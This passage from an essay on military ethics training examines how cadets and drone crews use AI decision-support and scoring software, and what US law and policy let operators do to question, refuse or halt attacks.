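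The fourth aspect is reasoning, which cadets practise through reflection and coaching after the game. A Bayesian model gives each course of action an ethical score and identifies the facts that most affect the score. The coaching draws on those facts, and the class discusses them. Major Grace Ryan, who advised the project, says her students discussed how legal and ethical considerations fitted their mission and their tolerance for risk, and whether they had delegated suitable tasks.

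TEELAWS gives the most practice in judgment, one of Rest's four components of moral behaviour. It gives less practice in motivation or in carrying out a decision, because the player is the commander and has no superior to contradict. A sensor operator would need a different game, in which the difficult step is telling a superior to hold.

Boston Graf, the cadet who led the project, says the ethical decision is usually also the best tactical one. This is often true, since killing civilians can turn a population against an army. But if most scenarios follow this pattern, cadets get little practice with harder ones, where sparing civilians lets a rocket crew escape or endangers their own soldiers.

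### What an ethical score could mean

Graf describes the score as a measure of how far an action adheres to the law of armed conflict, while Bartelt describes it as the model's confidence that the action complies. A score of 62 could therefore mean that an action is partly unlawful, or that it has a 62% chance of being lawful. The example below uses the second meaning, with invented numbers and a model that is probably much simpler than the real one.

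Suppose a commander wants to activate an autonomous weapon against military vehicles on a road for one hour. The only uncertain fact is whether civilians are using the road. The table gives the model's confidence that each course of action would be lawful.

| Course of action | No civilians on the road | Civilians on the road |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires without confirmation | 95% | 40% |
| A soldier confirms each target first | 97% | 85% |

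At first, the model puts the probability of civilians at 20%. The score for letting the weapon fire without confirmation is the average of the two figures in its row, weighted by how likely each situation is:

score = (0.80 × 95) + (0.20 × 40) = 84

A scout then reports people carrying water containers. Suppose such a report is 60% likely if civilians are using the road and 10% likely if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of civilians rises to 60%:

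P(civilians, given the report) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

The score for firing without confirmation falls to (0.40 × 95) + (0.60 × 40) = 62. The score for having a soldier confirm each target is (0.40 × 97) + (0.60 × 85), or about 90.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much each fact affects the score. Firing without confirmation would score 95 if civilians were certainly absent and 40 if they were certainly present, a difference of 55 points. If the weather could change the score by only five points, a coach should ask the cadet about civilians before asking about the weather. The analysis may be the most valuable part of the system because it directs the cadet's attention to the evidence that the decision depends on.

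The score has several weaknesses. Somebody had to choose the 40% and the 85%, and different choices could reverse the ranking. The score also leaves out how bad a mistake would be. Two attacks could both score 90, even if an unlawful result would kill one person in the first and thirty in the second. The score measures only legal compliance, so a cadet who thinks a lawful attack would still be wrong gets no credit for that judgment.

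### Learning to satisfy the scorer

A quick score lets cadets try several plans in one lesson and see how a new fact changes each plan's score. It also shows them what the designers reward. In the invented example, adding a soldier to confirm targets raises the score by 28 points. Cadets would soon learn to raise their scores by adding one to every plan, even when the soldier would protect no one because they had only five minutes per target or could see only the software's own labels.

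Bartelt reports no evaluation of whether TEELAWS improves cadets' judgment. Ryan thinks it prepares them to use their best judgment. Her view has some weight because she has watched the discussions, but she also advised the project. Neither the score nor a lively class can show how the cadets would choose without the software. Graf hopes the Army will eventually use TEELAWS in every basic course for new officers. Before that, researchers could give half of the PY201 classes the software and the other half the same scenarios on paper, then test all the students on new cases that return no score.

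Some evidence suggests that cadets tailor their answers to whoever or whatever is scoring them. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes "Major Plato", a simulation that officer cadets used for a semester at the Ludovika University of Public Service in Hungary. A large language model generated leadership dilemmas, changed the story in response to each decision, and supplied simulated staff who sometimes only seemed to help. The study's material included the cadets' decisions, their reasons, and instructors' evaluations.

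Cadets often focused on what the system appeared to reward. They quickly settled on standard words such as "proportionality" and "necessity", even when these did not fit the situation. They repeated the wording of the instructions in their justifications and chose "safe" options that were unrealistic on operations. Some were willing to send machines in place of soldiers even when this increased the danger to civilians. The study compares this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

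Other cadets developed more thorough reasons, and several mentioned the simulation when explaining their decisions in later field exercises. The study gives no counts for either group. It is an interpretation of what happened at one university, and AI helped with the analysis. It makes gaming the scorer a realistic concern, but cannot show how common it is or whether it outweighs the benefit.

### AI as the instructor

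In Major Plato, instructors could choose the ethical issue for a session, but they usually let the software select one that suited the mission. A cadet on a simulated peacekeeping mission might receive a problem about distinguishing civilians from fighters. This makes scenarios more relevant, but cadets get less practice at noticing ethical issues themselves and may never learn to look for those the software leaves out.

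The software is fluent enough to be a demanding opponent in an argument. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how three faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's final oral examination, which tests senior officers' strategic thinking. All four systems passed without the college's core course materials, although one did significantly better than the others. An instructor could use such a system to argue against a cadet's decision, or to create many versions of the same case so that nobody can memorise the answer.

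If software can pass the examination, a persuasive written justification is weak evidence of a student's own thinking. Oral questioning without AI is a better test, because an instructor can change one fact and ask whether the student's conclusion still holds.

Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, warns that using AI in training can create dependence on it, and argues that forces must build "cognitive resilience" as they adopt it. For ethics training, this would mean sessions in which students must find the moral problem themselves. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* proposes using AI to widen the range of practice while keeping the instructor's debrief as the moral reference point. It also recommends that instructors grade students on their reasons, not on whether they agree with the software. Dividing the work between AI and instructor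 in this way is sensible, although nobody has yet compared it with teaching by AI alone.

### An exercise with a fallible machine

The exercise proposed below would give a drone crew practice at judging for themselves while using decision-support software. The evidence for its steps varies. Over several sessions, the crew would work through 20 simulated cases, including the white truck at the well.

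The sensor operator first watches the video without labels. She records what she sees, whether she would confirm the target, how sure she is and what would change her mind. She sees the software's output only after recording her answers. For the truck, she might write that two figures have climbed down, that they may be children, and that she wants another camera angle.

The software's recommendation is sound in 16 of the 20 cases. In two others it makes a factual error, perhaps by matching the wrong truck. In the remaining two it identifies the target correctly but makes a moral error, recommending an attack after leaving the people beside the target out of the harm estimate. The resulting 80% accuracy matches what Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommended for future experiments.

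Soldiers also need training for failures in other equipment. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes soldiers who received M16 rifles with little training and no cleaning kits, and then had them jam in firefights. A wrong label is harder to detect than a jammed rifle because it looks like a correct one. Instructors would therefore explain the conditions in which the software tends to fail. Otherwise crews might learn only to distrust it, as many of the Australian cadets did after one mistake.

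The operator then explains her decision, whether or not she agrees with the software. If only disagreement required an explanation, a tired operator would have one more reason to agree. She would have to cite something she had checked herself, rather than just repeat the software's classification, or say plainly that she had no such evidence and was relying on the software.

Next she says this to an instructor, who plays the commander and pushes back at least once. Practising the words aloud might make speaking up easier than it was for the Norwegian cadets who held their fire but did not warn the others. In some cases the instructor should have a good answer, such as another sensor's clear view of weapons, so that the operator also practises changing her mind.

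In the debrief, the instructor credits operators for their reasons before anyone reveals the outcome. Suppose one operator confirms the truck after a glance at the label, and it is carrying a rocket crew. Another asks to wait because of the two figures, and the crew escapes. The instructor should say that the second operator gave better reasons, even though the first had the better result. The group can still question whether the second operator gave enough weight to the people the next rocket might hit.

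Scoring only outcomes could even train operators to defer. If the software is right in 16 of 20 cases and an operator working alone would be right in 15, always agreeing with the software gives her the highest score she can be sure of. Instructors should still consider results, because an operator whose reasons sound excellent but whose decisions are poor over many cases may have learned only to talk well.

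| Step | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Record a judgment first | It reveals the operator's own view, but participants in the missile experiment by Holbrook and colleagues still reversed most answers when the robot disagreed |
| Include errors | Visible errors change how far people trust software; no experiment yet shows that they teach people when to trust it |
| Explain agreement | A proposal |
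| Speak to a resisting commander | A proposal, prompted by the cadets who stayed silent |
| Reward reasons in the debrief | Observations of Major Plato and gains in justifying decisions on the Swiss course, but no test with operators |

Researchers could test the whole exercise by randomly assigning some crews to it and others to the same number of hours in an ordinary simulator. Some weeks later, both groups would use software that makes unfamiliar errors, with some sessions at the end of a run of night shifts. The researchers would need to count how often crews accepted bad recommendations and how often they rejected good ones, because a crew that rejected every recommendation would never accept a bad one but would be useless to the soldiers it was meant to protect.

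### Training as part of just preparation

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic and the legal scholar Mitt Regan argue that states have moral duties when they prepare for war with AI-enabled weapons. They draw on *jus ante bellum*, the part of just war thinking that concerns preparation for war. BABL AI and Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023) warns that a state may provoke others to strike first if its preparations make them fear an overwhelming attack, and that automation in situations that need human judgment can turn a minor crisis into an armed conflict. Once fighting starts, poor testing or the wrong balance between machines and people increases the risk to the innocent. States therefore have a duty not to deploy these weapons without rigorous testing.

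This argument supports testing the crews as well as the equipment. Engineers can measure how often software labels a truck correctly, but the danger to civilians also depends on whether a crew notices a wrong label. If well-trained crews accepted most of the bad recommendations in an exercise, the state would have a reason to change the system or delay its use, not just to retrain the crews.

Delay can do harm if an enemy is fielding similar weapons, or if the software would spare civilians whom people acting without it would have killed. But a state that rushes gives its rivals a reason to rush too, one of the dangers that concern Regan and Davidovic. Commanders could limit the delay by running simulator trials with crews while engineers are still testing the software.

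## When an operator may refuse, question or stop an attack

A sensor operator can notice two small figures at a well, think the case through and say "hold", but the commander can still order the strike. What she may do then depends on the law on military orders and the authority her unit gives her. That law is based on the assumption that soldiers can recognise a criminal order, but an operator often has only some of the facts.

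### Orders that nobody may obey

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers people who commit war crimes under orders. An order excuses them only if they were legally obliged to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The article has a similar effect to a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, though it does not state one, because a soldier who commits a war crime on such an order cannot use the order as a defence.

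An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order when it tried border policemen who had shot dozens of villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The villagers were coming home from work and did not know about a new curfew. The court compared the order's illegality to a black flag flying above it, a flag that anyone could see without legal training.

The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, but its military law is similar. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who disobeys one takes the risk of being wrong about whether it is lawful. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

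Some orders are plainly unlawful. In the unpublished conference paper *Virtuous Leadership in Combat*, Redgwell, Beadle and Robson (2024) recall how Sergeant Alexander Blackman of the Royal Marines told two marines in Afghanistan to stop giving first aid to a badly wounded fighter. Blackman then shot the man and remarked that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. A court convicted him of murder, which an appeal court later reduced to manslaughter. Everyone present could tell without legal advice that killing a helpless prisoner was a crime, so the hard part in such a case is finding the courage to object.

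### Lawful attacks that seem wrong

Suppose the commander accepts that the figures at the well may be children, but judges that their deaths would not be excessive compared with stopping a rocket crew. The operator thinks this is wrong. Unless the harm is plainly excessive, the order is not manifestly unlawful, and she has little legal basis to refuse it under American law. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying a lawful order. She could apply for discharge as a conscientious objector, but only if she objects to all war, and the process would take months.

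German law gives conscience more weight. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq, which he considered illegal. Germany's Federal Administrative Court cleared him in 2005, relying on the constitution's protection of conscience. However, Pfaff had time to explain his refusal, and no troops in the field were waiting for his decision.

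An operator can often hold fire without refusing an order, because permission to fire is not an order to fire. This distinction recurs in Redgwell's 14 interviews with leaders from two British infantry battalions who had fought in Afghanistan. Some soldiers understood the rules there to let them shoot a person digging in the ground, since he might be planting a bomb. One leader, whom the paper calls Roger, said the rule allowed him to shoot if he thought it appropriate but did not require him to.

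Another leader, Ted, was on sentry duty with a less experienced soldier when they saw someone digging on a track at night. Ted pointed out that farmers dig at night because the days are too hot, and that a night sight might show a man in his eighties. Ted broke no rule by holding back, and he believed the other soldier would have fired if he hadn't spoken up.

These are the leaders' own accounts, and the researchers chose people who could tell their stories well. Nobody could check whether the man on the track was a farmer. The interviews are still good evidence that soldiers can judge whether to act on a permission, and can teach a colleague to do so during a shift.

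The white truck could put an operator in several legal positions:

| What the commander wants | Legal position in the United States | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| To kill people whom both of them know to be civilians taking no part in the fighting | Manifestly unlawful | Refuse, as the law requires |
| To hear "confirmed" although she has confirmed nothing | An order to make a false official statement, which is an offence | Report only what she sees |
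| To strike on other evidence, accepting some civilian harm | Presumed lawful unless the harm is plainly excessive | Object and ask for the reasons; refusal risks punishment |
| To let the crew attack when it sees fit | Lawful to attack or to wait, if the target is lawful | Wait |

### Seeing only part of the case

An order can lead to a terrible mistake without looking wrong to the person who receives it. The sailors who launch a cruise missile may receive only coordinates, from which they cannot tell that a compound has become a school. If the order was unlawful, Article 33 would probably excuse them, because they did not know that it was and could not have seen it. Excusing them is fair, but it does not protect the children in the school.

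A partial view is also a poor basis for refusing an attack. An operator who sees a man carrying water may not know that another sensor recorded him loading a rocket an hour earlier. Her commander, in turn, may not have seen what she saw, such as people climbing down from a truck. How far each should defer to the other depends on the issue. The operator is usually the better judge of what is on her screen, so she has good reason to insist on what she sees when the issue is distinction. The commander usually knows more about the military advantage, so the operator has less reason to trust her own view of proportionality. In both cases she has a strong reason to report what she sees, even if she has only a weak reason to refuse.

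The law presumes that a superior's order is lawful because the superior has legal authority and is accountable for using it. Software has no legal authority and cannot be held accountable, so its recommendations have no authority of their own. An operator who rejects a recommendation disobeys an order only if a commander has ordered her to act on it.

Analysts can be even further from the attack, and may never learn how the armed forces used their work. In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said in an open letter that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. They objected to surveillance of people with no connection to violence, and said the authorities used private information to pressure some of these people into becoming informers. The military replied that it had no record of such violations, and criticised the reservists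 for going to the press before raising their concerns with their commanders. About 200 other members of the unit signed a letter condemning the reservists. In early 2015 the military dismissed the 43 from reserve duty.

The complaint that the reservists went to the press first is partly fair, since a commander cannot correct a practice nobody has reported. But they objected to a system of surveillance, and nobody could judge whether that system was just from a single file. They also refused openly and in advance, which gave the unit time to replace them. An analyst who secretly withheld a report during an operation could leave soldiers in danger without their knowing it. The dismissals enforced discipline, but they also removed people who were unusually willing to question the purpose of their work.

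### What policy promises

American policy calls for human judgment but does not guarantee that an operator can stop a particular attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, need not include a human in the loop, and a considered decision to deploy the weapon can be enough.

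The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. It also requires training and tactics, techniques and procedures for each system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface well enough to make informed decisions. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to leave out much of the software that ranks targets for people to approve.

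Members of Congress have tried to close this gap. A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to let commanders and operators exercise ultimate human responsibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate wording would make it harder for a defence secretary to withdraw the promise, but an operator would still have to work out what level was appropriate during her shift.

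The Pentagon's principle of "responsible" AI, adopted in 2020, also covers software that is not a weapon. As Kuennen quotes it, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. The Pentagon called for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring in six tenets it added in a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that manages education on the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised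 posts by February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish how common these problems are, but with so few education staff, many operators will probably hear little about the principle.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders an update to the directive within 90 days and requires annual reviews. It stresses the chain of command and commanders' accountability, and its published text does not require human judgment over the use of force. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would manage the risks of any change that limited commanders' and operators' judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Gallego also questioned whether the "compressed" timetable left enough time for analysis. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's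 AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 wording is the best public guide.

The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a possible future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a human initiates them. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice. By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*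 (Vincent, 2026).

British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. Neither Britain nor NATO appears to have announced a decision. The official's argument is about speed, and it is strongest for defence against missiles. It doesn't justify removing a person from an attack on a building when there is time for human judgment.

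Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, thinks policymakers focus too much on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. He wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement. Operators could then learn which judgments are theirs to make and which someone has already made. The definition could also become an excuse for giving operators no means to intervene, so it should specify when an operator can stop the weapon and what happens if the situation changes after launch.

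### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with a military or intelligence background, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. At the time, US forces were striking boats that the government said were carrying drugs, and President Trump had sent troops into American cities. Trump accused the six of seditious behaviour "punishable by death". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the video encouraged troops to distrust their commanders and damaged discipline. Critics also noted that the lawmakers had not identified any illegal order.

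The lawmakers stated the law correctly but left out the risk a soldier takes by refusing an order that turns out to be lawful. A young sensor operator could hear the message and still not know how to recognise an illegal order. Hegseth's concern about discipline was therefore reasonable, but more instruction would have addressed it better than punishment.

In January 2026 Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, and began proceedings to reduce his rank as a retired Navy captain. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge blocked the action against Kelly on free-speech grounds while his lawsuit continued. The government appealed. The ruling did not change the law on orders, and it gave serving operators no new protection because it concerned a retired officer who sits in Congress. Some operators may have concluded that even asking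 about illegal orders could harm their careers.

One of the boat strikes shows how hard it can be to apply a clear rule. American forces struck a boat on 2 September 2025, then struck it again and killed two men who had survived the first attack. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. But when members of Congress later watched the video, some Democrats saw two helpless men in the water, while the Republican senator Tom Cotton saw men trying to right the boat and stay in the fight. An operator watching live might also have been unsure whether the rule applied.

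### The case against wide moral autonomy

Wide moral autonomy here means letting operators refuse any attack they sincerely believe is wrong, even if it is lawful. Huntington's objection from discipline applies to remote crews too. An infantry platoon needs to know that help will come when it calls. If each member of a drone crew could refuse on grounds of conscience, soldiers on the ground would depend on the personal views of whoever was on shift.

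A general right to refuse lawful orders would also conflict with civilian control. Elected governments decide when and for what purpose to fight, and armed forces that chose which lawful policies to carry out could overrule voters. Soldiers with opposing political views could use such a right. It would cover both the Israeli soldiers who have refused to serve in the occupied territories and those who refused in 2005 to help remove Jewish settlers from Gaza.

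Conscience can also be wrong, even when it is strongly felt. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Real soldiers misjudge what they see. A right to object would probably not have prevented Ramos's mistaken order to fire in Afghanistan, because the soldiers best placed to object had supplied the mistaken reports.

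These objections succeed against an unlimited right to refuse, but they are much weaker against a duty to report doubts or a limited right to pause an attack. An operator who says "children at the vehicle" is giving the commander a fact he needs to carry out the government's policy lawfully, not challenging that policy. The Unit 8200 reservists did challenge a policy, so the argument from civilian control applies more strongly to them, although they refused only their own participation and could not stop the surveillance.

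Commanders and software can be wrong too. A second person's doubt is useful if she has noticed something the others missed, but not if she relies on the same faulty report. Ramos argues for human decisions only in close combat, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean.

Roger's story is the only clear example of disobedience in the paper by Redgwell and colleagues. His patrol base radioed that a soldier's father had died and directed Roger to tell the soldier. The patrol was two kilometres from base, on the far side of a known Taliban stronghold. Roger waited until they got back to tell him, because a grieving man with a loaded weapon might have endangered himself and everyone else.

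The paper treats this as good judgment, and it probably was. Roger knew the immediate danger better than the person at the radio, and he only delayed the order. But his decision was not about whether to attack anyone, and a sensor operator often knows less about the danger on the ground than the people she supports. The case supports a narrow rule that a person may delay an order when they can see a danger the sender cannot, and should report the delay as soon as possible.

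### A limited right to halt

A halt is less drastic than a refusal because it leaves the final decision with the commander. Any crew member could briefly halt an attack by naming a specific doubt. The commander could then get another camera angle, accept the doubt, or overrule it and record the reason.

Allowing more people to halt catches more mistakes but also causes more delays. Suppose that 5 of every 100 proposed attacks are mistaken. Each crew member would notice a mistaken attack half the time, and would wrongly halt a sound one 5% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people halts an attack is:

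P(halt) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here *p* is each person's chance of halting that kind of attack.

| People who may halt | Mistaken attacks halted, of 5 | Sound attacks halted, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 13.5 |

With three people, about three halts in four would interrupt a sound attack. That may be acceptable when a halt takes two minutes and the target is a building, but it could be disastrous when a rocket crew is about to fire. Having three people also helps less if they all trust the same label. Commanders could therefore set the rule by type of mission, with a broad right to halt planned attacks and a narrower one when troops are under fire.

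Operators can use their right to refuse, question or stop an attack only if the equipment allows it. A halt button is not enough if the weapon completes its attack in half a second, or if one operator is watching forty weapons. The operator could then become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the system's mistakes despite having little control over them.

### Practising the words and protecting the speaker

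Airlines began teaching crews to raise concerns in stages after accidents in which junior pilots had hinted at a danger instead of naming it. An operator can learn a similar sequence, in which each phrase states more plainly what she wants. She might begin with "I see two small figures and cannot confirm", then say "I am concerned that they are children and I need another angle", and finally "Stop, children at the vehicle." Fixed wording also makes it harder for others to soften a warning when they pass it on, as happened with the Uruzgan analysts' reports.

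Crews could also rehearse refusal, because people who recognise a problem may still say nothing. Most of the Norwegian cadets who held their fire said nothing. In an exercise, an instructor would order a trainee to fire on people who had clearly surrendered. The trainee would ask the instructor to repeat the order in case she had misheard, state the fact that made it unlawful, refuse it, and report it to another authority. Other exercises should include a lawful order that she dislikes, so that she also practises objecting and then obeying. A course with only criminal orders would teach trainees to treat every disagreement as a reason to refuse.

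Kuennen recommends regular "moral reminders", which could come from the AI system. Before an attack, for example, the screen might display a question about what the operator has checked herself. Crews would soon click through a question that never changed, so one about the particular target would work better.

People will use these phrases only if they expect to keep their jobs afterward. American law forbids reprisals against service members who report suspected violations of law to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. It gives less protection to an operator who considers a lawful attack wrong, and it does not excuse refusing a lawful order. A unit could also bar anyone from giving an operator a lower evaluation for halting an attack in good faith, and have someone outside the unit review complaints.

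Operators also need direct access to legal advice. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders but does not mention the crews who carry out an attack. A direct line to a duty lawyer would let a sensor operator report a fact that the commander had not passed on. The lawyer must be free to give an unwelcome answer, and military lawyers may have become more cautious about doing so after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025.

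Legal advice does not settle whether a lawful attack is right. Daniel Strand, the ethics chair at the US Air Force's Air University, distinguishes what is lawful from what is right, and thinks chaplains can help commanders judge what is right. In EIN Presswire's *Air University ethics chair discusses judgment, readiness in military operations*, he adds that religious affairs personnel, who work alongside chaplains, often see moral tensions that leaders miss. Between shifts, a chaplain with the right security clearance could help an operator think through a troubling strike in confidence. But the chaplain cannot pass on what the operator says without the operator's consent, so the unit still needs an open way to report a problem with a target.

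Operators will learn most about their right to halt an attack from what happens after someone uses it mistakenly. Suppose an operator stops the attack on the truck, the rocket crew escapes, and the figures turn out to have been adult fighters. As in a training debrief, reviewers should judge her reasons and not just the outcome, and ask whether a second camera could have resolved her doubt in time. They might recommend a shorter pause for similar missions. If her next appraisal calls her hesitant, the rest of the squadron will probably stop using the right.
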